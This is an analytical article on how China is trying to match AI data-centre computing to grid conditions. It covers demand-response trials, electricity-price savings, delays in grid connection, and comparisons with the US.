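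Neither account states whether the reduction came from computing tasks, cooling or backup power, or how long it lasted. To achieve it through computing alone, the centres would have had to idle about 210,000 AI processors, at 480 watts each. They could have paused large training runs within 10 minutes, but moving that much work elsewhere in that time would have required a huge amount of spare computing capacity. Batteries and generators could also have responded in time. Until State Grid publishes a breakdown, the event is evidence that data centres can relieve the grid quickly, but only weak evidence that their computing is flexible.

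A much smaller British trial is more informative on that point because it measured how far, how fast and for how long the computing itself could respond. The published accounts of the Jibei event cover only the speed and total size of the response. In December 2025, the grid company National Grid and its partners tested Emerald AI's software on 96 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) in London. They simulated more than 200 grid events over five days, and the cluster reached the requested power level each time, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. It cut demand by up to 40% while critical work continued, shed 30% in about 30 seconds in one test, and followed requests lasting up to 10 hours. National Grid has an interest in the result, since its investment arm owns part of Emerald AI.

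In September, two data centres in Wuhan connected 15 MW of flexible load to Hubei's virtual power plant platform. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) describes this as Central China's first market-based transaction of its kind. The 15 MW is the load the centres made available, and they may not have reduced their consumption by that amount.

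Yangzhou, in Jiangsu, has surplus electricity because renewables make up more than 60% of its generating capacity. In an early test, a company that analyses drone images moved a night-time job to the next morning, according to CCTV's *算力也能“跨省搬家”* (2026). State Grid's Yangzhou company and a local data company opened a permanent platform on 28 October, about three months later than planned. It connects 24 computing pools and more than 5,000 registered users, and shifts tasks that can wait to times when green power is cheap and plentiful, according to Zhang's *全国首个城市级算电协同平台投运* (2026).

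Zhang also reports that a company making animated dramas cut its computing costs by 70% after adopting a new AI model. Cheaper electricity could hardly have produced such a large saving.

Other grid companies are running similar tests. China Southern moved tasks from Guangzhou to Guizhou, which reduced load by only 1.6 kW. According to chinapolicy, the operator of the Ulanqab data-centre base, on Inner Mongolia Power's grid, makes more than 30% of capacity flexible by running training at midday and backups at night. The operator has reason to do this every day because its own wind and solar plant supplies part of its power.

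### Can the trials become routine?

Peak relief is most valuable to the grid where data centres are concentrated. In State Grid Jibei's area, they use more than 10% of the electricity. Wang Zesen of the company's research institute told Yicai Global that connecting a project to a substation of 220 kilovolts or above takes at least three to five years. If data centres could reliably cut 100 MW on the few evenings of the year when demand is highest, the existing lines could serve more customers in the meantime. The benefit is smaller nationally for now. An NEA official told CCTV in July that air conditioning accounted for most of the growth in summer load and that data centres had little effect on the overall balance of supply and demand.

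Some provinces also have surplus renewable power to absorb. Liao Yu of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance told Yicai Global that afternoon electricity prices had already fallen below zero in places including Shandong and Sichuan when wind and solar output was high. An operator there could move work from the night to the afternoon without the cost of transferring data to another province, but the site would still need chips that are free in the afternoon.

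Yue Hao of State Grid Jibei argues that income from virtual power plants or time-of-day tariffs rarely covers the risk to computing, and that most trials therefore remain experiments. Yue cites an Amazon estimate that a one-minute interruption costs $5 million, or about 34 million yuan. According to chinapolicy's summary, operators currently take part because of pressure over their environmental and social record.

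Reducing load by 100 MW for two hours would save about 114,000 yuan at the high price gap. The expected loss would exceed that saving if the reduction had more than a 1 in 300 chance of causing an interruption as expensive as Amazon's figure. That figure may be far too high for an ordinary Chinese data centre, and slowing a training run is much less dangerous than cutting its power. Even so, an operator would want either a very low risk or a payment well above the electricity saving.

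Better prices might not be enough. Liu Zhi of Tsinghua University's Energy Internet Research Institute says that energy teams at the largest computing companies have no authority to redirect computing. The teams that do have it see little reason to accept a risk for savings that are very small relative to their revenue. Electricity may make up most of the building's running costs, but the people scheduling the chips care more about keeping them busy.

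One possible solution is to let computing customers decide when their tasks run. Hu Xingzan of the energy company Envision told Guo that data centres should separate urgent from deferrable tasks and charge different prices for tokens at different times of day. Customers who did not need an answer until morning could then choose a cheaper hour, and the operator could better predict its load. Huang Zhen of Alibaba Cloud suggests asking AI agents directly whether their tasks can wait.

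Grid companies also cannot see the workloads inside a data centre, only its meter and the substation that serves it, according to Wang Zesen. Grid companies, investors and regulators have not settled how to share information about those workloads. *算力任务与电力负荷如何精准同频共振* (Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that experts at an energy conference in June described precisely matching computing tasks to electrical load as a problem that nobody in the world had solved.

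State Grid Jibei has built a partial substitute. Pan (2026) reports in *冀北亿千瓦级新能源场景服务京津冀产业协同发展* that its monitoring platform infers computing activity from electricity data and analyses the consumption curves of 117 data centres. These curves can help planners see which sites are nearly empty, when each one peaks and how far its load fell during an event, but not which tasks have deadlines. A site that has paused its computing can also look the same at the grid meter as one that has switched to batteries.

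State Grid Shanghai is measuring how much electricity different chips and models use per token, compiling a register of the city's data centres, and setting up checks before, during and after each transfer of computing work. These measures would help it predict how much load a transfer will remove, but they depend on operators sharing data about their workloads.

Market payments for flexibility have only just begun. Wang Chunhui, a professor at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, notes that these payments still lack clear local rules despite the 2026 action plan. Yicai Global's account of the Wuhan deal gives no price, so it is unclear whether the deal would cover an operator's costs. In Guangdong, on China Southern's grid, three large telecom data centres have taken part in the spot market through a virtual power plant since May 2026. They do more deferrable work when prices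 fall and less when prices rise, so price changes give them a reason to adjust on ordinary days as well as during shortages.

Wang Zesen told Guo that early coordination requires data centres to pay for modifications and the grid to pay for expansion, so both will have to spend money before they save any. Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, launched a scheduling service in September that spares its customers the upfront expense. Partners pay for the equipment, and the service takes a share of the savings, according to *新华网发布“算电协同智能调度服务平台”* (2026). The service aims to cut data centres' energy costs by 5% to 12% through scheduling and direct green power. A site running steadily at 100 MW and paying 0.45 yuan per kWh would save 20 to 47 million yuan a year, before Xinhuanet and its partners take their share.

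## What coordination does to the cost and speed of AI compute

Direct renewable supply should cut a data centre's electricity price by about 0.1 yuan per kWh. The saving is large for the company that owns the building, but it is less than 1% of the cost of renting an AI chip. An earlier grid connection would be worth far more, but the published Chinese measures do not offer one in return for flexible load.

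### Electricity prices by location

The expected price in Zhongwei is 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20% below the local average, which implies an average of about 0.45 yuan. In Zhangjiakou, a dedicated line from wind and solar plants to a computing base run by Chindata should lower the price by about 0.1 yuan per kWh, according to Guo Xiaotong (2026), *张家口4个算力中心项目获批绿电直连项目*. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh, so a cut of 0.1 yuan per kWh saves it about 88 million yuan a year.

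Both figures are forecasts. The Zhongwei price depends on a wind farm that Datang plans to open in late 2026, and work on the Chindata line had not begun by early September. It is unclear whether the Zhangjiakou saving applies to all the site's power or only to what arrives over the line. If direct supply covers 40% of consumption, as in Ulanqab, and only that part gets cheaper, a 100 MW site would save 35 million yuan instead of 88 million.

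Moving to a cheaper region can save more. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud estimated the saving at 5 billion yuan a year for 1 GW, or 0.57 yuan per kWh. For comparison, Caixin Global reports a standard commercial rate of about 0.75 yuan per kWh in Lingang, Shanghai.

| Location and supply | Price (yuan per kWh) | Annual bill at 100 MW (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingang, standard commercial rate | 0.75 | 657 |
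| Zhongwei, local average | 0.45 | 394 |
| Zhongwei, direct solar and wind (expected) | 0.36 | 315 |

Electricity at the new Zhongwei project is 0.39 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at Lingang, which saves 3.4 billion yuan a year for 1 GW. To save the 5 billion yuan Wang estimates, the western site would have to pay only 0.18 yuan, 76% less than Lingang. Zhao and colleagues report that Tencent's small trial site in Chifeng, in eastern Inner Mongolia, gets electricity about 40% cheaper. Wang may have had a more expensive coastal city in mind, or counted only the computing equipment in the 1 GW and added cooling on top, but the estimate still looks high.

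Most of the price gap between Lingang and Zhongwei is due to geography. A company that moved west would save 0.30 yuan at the ordinary local price, and direct supply would save it another 0.09 yuan. East Data, West Compute was steering data centres towards the larger saving before compute-electricity coordination became national policy.

Direct supply still costs more per kWh than subsidised grid power or power bought under contract, says Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to chinapolicy. This is compatible with the Zhangjiakou forecast, because whether direct supply is cheaper depends on what the data centre would otherwise pay. Local government subsidies lower the price that a dedicated line has to compete with, and the project still needs batteries or backup from the grid.

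Data centre operators hope to lower their power costs by buying directly from generators. HiCloud, which owns an underwater data centre off Lingang, has a cable to an offshore wind farm but buys the power through State Grid at the standard rate, which Caixin Global puts at more than double the wind farm's direct cost. People in the industry expect direct purchase to make the project's second phase much cheaper. It would not remove the whole difference, because part of the standard rate pays for the grid that supplies the site in calm weather.

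Batteries can also lower electricity bills without a new power line or changes to the computing. In Shanghai, the highest electricity price of the day can be 4.6 times the lowest. The AI company SenseTime charges an 18 MW battery station at its Lingang site when power is cheap and uses it when power is expensive. Together with software that predicts the site's load, this has reduced its annual electricity costs by 7%. At Lingang's standard rate, that is about 0.05 yuan per kWh, half the saving expected in Zhangjiakou.

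### Electricity's share of the cost of computing

These savings matter less to the total cost of AI compute than one estimate suggests. Dagong Credit quotes another institution as putting electricity at 60% to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but that share can only describe the cost of running the building. It cannot include the AI chips, which cost much more.

Tang and Yang cite a March 2026 rental price of about 16 yuan an hour for an Nvidia H100, which is a rough guide to the full cost. Including its share of the server and cooling, the chip draws about 1.4 kW. An hour's electricity costs 1.05 yuan in Lingang, or 6.6% of the rental price, and 0.50 yuan in Zhongwei, or 3.2%. Moving from Lingang to Zhongwei saves 3.4% of the rental price. The expected cut of 0.1 yuan per kWh in Zhangjiakou would save 0.9%.

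The calculation assumes that chips cost the same to rent everywhere and that all of them are busy. It also shows why companies in the same building can disagree about how much cheap power matters. For a landlord who rents out space and pays the electricity bill, a difference of 0.1 yuan per kWh may determine whether the site makes a profit. A company that owns or rents the chips would gain more from keeping them busy an extra 1% of the time than from the same difference in power price.

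### Waiting for a connection

A large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and construct. The gap is widening because computing centres are being built faster. Yu Junxiang of Huawei told Yicai that a typical project now takes 10 to 12 months, down from 18 in 2025. Yang Kun of Envision expects construction to take six to nine months once the design is final, compared with 12 to 24 months for an ordinary power connection. The 12 to 24 months probably applies where a nearby substation has spare capacity.

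Delay is expensive because AI servers lose value while they sit idle. At 1.4 kW per chip, a 100 MW site holds about 71,000 chips, which could earn up to 830 million yuan a month at the H100 rental price. If the chips arrive on time but the power comes a month late, that lost income equals more than nine years of saving 0.1 yuan per kWh on electricity. An operator should therefore prefer an expensive site with power available now to a cheap one where power comes later.

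Developers can avoid the wait by building where the grid already has spare capacity. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models this approach worldwide. It projects that 10% to 15% of data centres will still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if planners rely on expanding local energy systems. It also finds that building where there is spare energy, and sending work there over fibre, could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online, with energy costs 17% to 20% lower. The approach resembles a global version of East Data, West Compute and has the same limits on which work can move.

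### Fitting more computing on existing lines

Flexible load could shorten the wait where the grid is already crowded. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW, and its other customers use 20 MW for most of the year but 50 MW on the hottest evenings. A data centre that never reduces its demand can draw only 50 MW. If it can drop to 50 MW on those evenings, it can draw 80 MW for the rest of the year without a new line.

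*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for three data centres on a standard test network, hour by hour over a year. With no flexibility, the network could supply 4,635 MW of data centres. Postponing work raised that by 21%, and moving work between sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW, because work that could not be postponed could often be moved, and vice versa. The test network is not Chinese, and the model plans the whole year at once, so a real operator, who has to predict when lines will be full, would gain less.

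Regulators in the United States have begun to offer access to the grid in return for flexibility. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 Texas law requires large users to install remote disconnection equipment and to cut their load in grid emergencies. Proposed reforms in PJM, the grid region that includes northern Virginia, would let users of 50 MW or more connect without a guarantee of full supply if they agree to cut back when the grid is constrained. These reforms are still contested.

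The Chinese measures offer different rewards. Jia reports that the 2026 action plan supports market access and the use of price signals. An NEA plan for 2026 to 2028, summarised by Yicai in July, calls for using data centres' ability to shift computing load to other times and places. Neither account mentions a faster connection for data centres that agree to shift their load. The nearest equivalent is in the direct-connection rules, which let a project declare a smaller grid capacity and pay less for it, but this does not move the project up the connection queue.

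Faster grid connection could give operators a much stronger incentive to offer flexibility than cheap electricity. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) argues that an operator will offer flexibility only if doing so earns more than the computing it gives up, which the paper calls the value of compute load. At the H100 rental price, that value is about 11 yuan per kWh, 15 to 30 times the electricity prices in the table, and no ordinary electricity tariff will reach it. But a 100 MW site that idled 30% of its chips for 50 hours a year would lose about 17 million yuan, less than it could earn by opening one day earlier.

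A grid company would need to be sure of getting the reduction in power use, because it would have relied on it when connecting other customers. A meter reading would be enough to confirm the reduction, whether the operator paused a training run or switched to batteries, so the company would not need to see the computing workloads.

### Empty data centres

Building the grid early is also risky, because data centres in the north-west reach only 30% of their planned load by the fifth year, according to Yue Hao. If State Grid builds lines and substations for 100 MW and the site draws 30 MW, most of that investment earns nothing, and other electricity users may have to pay for it.

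An underused site also loses the benefit of cheap power. The fixed transmission charge for a 100 MW direct connection in northern Hebei is about 5.7 million yuan a month, which comes to 0.08 yuan per kWh at full load but 0.26 yuan at 30%. The difference is larger than the saving expected in Zhangjiakou. An operator can avoid this by declaring a small connection at first, if the grid company will enlarge it when customers arrive.

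China already had 31.9 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024, most of it on State Grid's network, according to *From Grid to Chip*. Official counts of data-centre electricity use in 2025 imply an average load of 19 to 22 GW, or at most about 70% of that capacity.

Ulanqab, on Inner Mongolia Power's grid, had signed contracts for more than 7 million server racks by October 2026, up from the 5 million that Zhao and colleagues reported earlier in the year. By comparison, Zhangjiakou's 53 working data centres have 1.07 million racks. Signed contracts are therefore a poor guide to how much power a city will need. Yue warns that high forecasts of computing demand can be up to double the low ones.

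### When flexibility lowers costs for everyone

An operator's savings differ from the power system's savings. Khanal and colleagues modelled the cost of building and running the power systems of PJM and South Korea. In their main case, 30% of data-centre load always had to run, 50% could move in time or place, and 20% could switch off for a small part of the year.

| Power system | Change in total cost, 2028 | Change in total cost, 2038 | Main source of the saving |
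|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | −6.3% | −19.4% | Moving work between regions |
| South Korea | −0.3% | −1.2% | Moving work to sunny hours |

In the PJM model, computing work moved out of northern Virginia, mostly to Illinois, which avoided new power stations. But about two-thirds of the 2038 saving came from lower costs of meeting, or failing to meet, clean-energy and reliability rules, and much of that saving would not carry over to China. PJM also has more than three times as much data-centre load as Korea in the 2028 case, which explains part of the difference between them.

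China resembles Virginia in that its data centres are concentrated in a few places, and Korea in its central planning and plentiful solar power. The Korean result suggests that using surplus solar power will, on its own, save the power system little money. Flexibility is likely to be worth more in places like Zhangjiakou, where it can postpone building a new substation.

Operators can also make large savings without helping the grid. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) simulated 11 data centres in Texas whose operators moved work to the cheapest places and hours. Their electricity bills fell by 7% to 29%, depending on the operator and the season, but their combined peak demand rose by almost 30%, from 7.2 to 9.2 GW in summer, because so many jobs ran in the same cheap hours.

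Shifting work only in time reduced the hours when lines were full by 34%, and shifting it only between sites reduced them by 16%. When operators could do both, the improvement disappeared. Wu and colleagues, however, found that the two kinds of flexibility work better together. The results probably differ because their model schedules work to fit within the lines' limits, while the Texas operators see only prices and try to minimise their own bills.

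A wider simulation by Pan and colleagues let prices respond to the data centres. At one Texas location, electricity that had been almost free in some hours rose to about $10 per megawatt-hour. Batteries make money by charging in those hours, and their weekly income there fell by a third. The time needed to recover the cost of a battery rose from about 12 to 17 years, longer than its assumed life of 15. The simulations assume that moving or interrupting jobs costs nothing, so their results are an upper limit, but they show how flexible computing could discourage investment in storage that the grid needs.

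Chinese trials are far too small to cause this problem yet, but the NEA's forecast implies an average data-centre load of 91 GW by 2030. If 30% of it were flexible, as the operator in Ulanqab reports for its own site, about 27 GW could move to the same sunny afternoons. Limiting how quickly each site may change its demand would not be enough, because Pan and colleagues still found large shifts in congestion with such limits in place. State Grid Jibei's request in August avoided the problem because the grid company chose the time and the area. For prices to avoid it too, they would have to reflect conditions on local lines.

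### The comparison with the United States

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, thinks China's habit of building matters most. American electricity demand was flat for two decades, so companies invested too little in the grid, while China's grid grew along with demand. Jia reports that China plans to invest more than 5 trillion yuan in its grid from 2026 to 2030.

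Several observers outside China agree that electricity is holding the United States back. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore says the United States does not make enough transformers and has to import them, some from China. Digitimes' *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026), a commentary from the Taiwanese trade press, adds local politics and environmental reviews to the causes of delay. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China while urging Washington to speed up power construction, which would benefit the company.

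Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that as AI models become interchangeable, the contest will be decided by the price of the service, which electricity will determine. Current rental prices do not support this, since electricity is only 3% to 7% of the H100 rental price at the Chinese rates above. If rental prices fell by three-quarters, the gap in electricity costs between Lingang and Zhongwei would equal 14% of the rental price, and Xie's argument would be much stronger.

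China's national surplus also helps individual data centres less than its size suggests. A Chinese substation takes three to five years, not much less than the four to eight years the International Energy Agency gives for transmission lines in advanced economies, though the two are different kinds of project. Moving the surplus to where companies want it is also difficult. Yuan notes that variable output and the high cost of long-distance transmission hamper green power trading between provinces, and Economic Daily reported in June 2026 that the rules for trading across regions and pricing direct connections were still incomplete.

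Chips are the other limit. Caixin Global describes a structural shortage of high-end chips in China, which also makes flexible computing harder because a task can only be moved to where a chip is free. Even so, China's AI computing capacity is growing quickly. Jia puts it at 2,592 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year.

The state newspaper Global Times reports progress with Chinese-made chips. Its article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals of the AI race?* (Li Xuanmin and Chi Jingyi, 2026) describes a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 of them, which could meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for tokens if used only for inference.

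Wang Yongzhen argues that cheap green power can make up for China's weakness in chips and software. This is partly right for running costs. A chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work costs about as much to power in Zhongwei as an efficient one in Lingang. But the less efficient chip also needs twice the grid capacity, so using weaker chips would worsen the shortage of substations.
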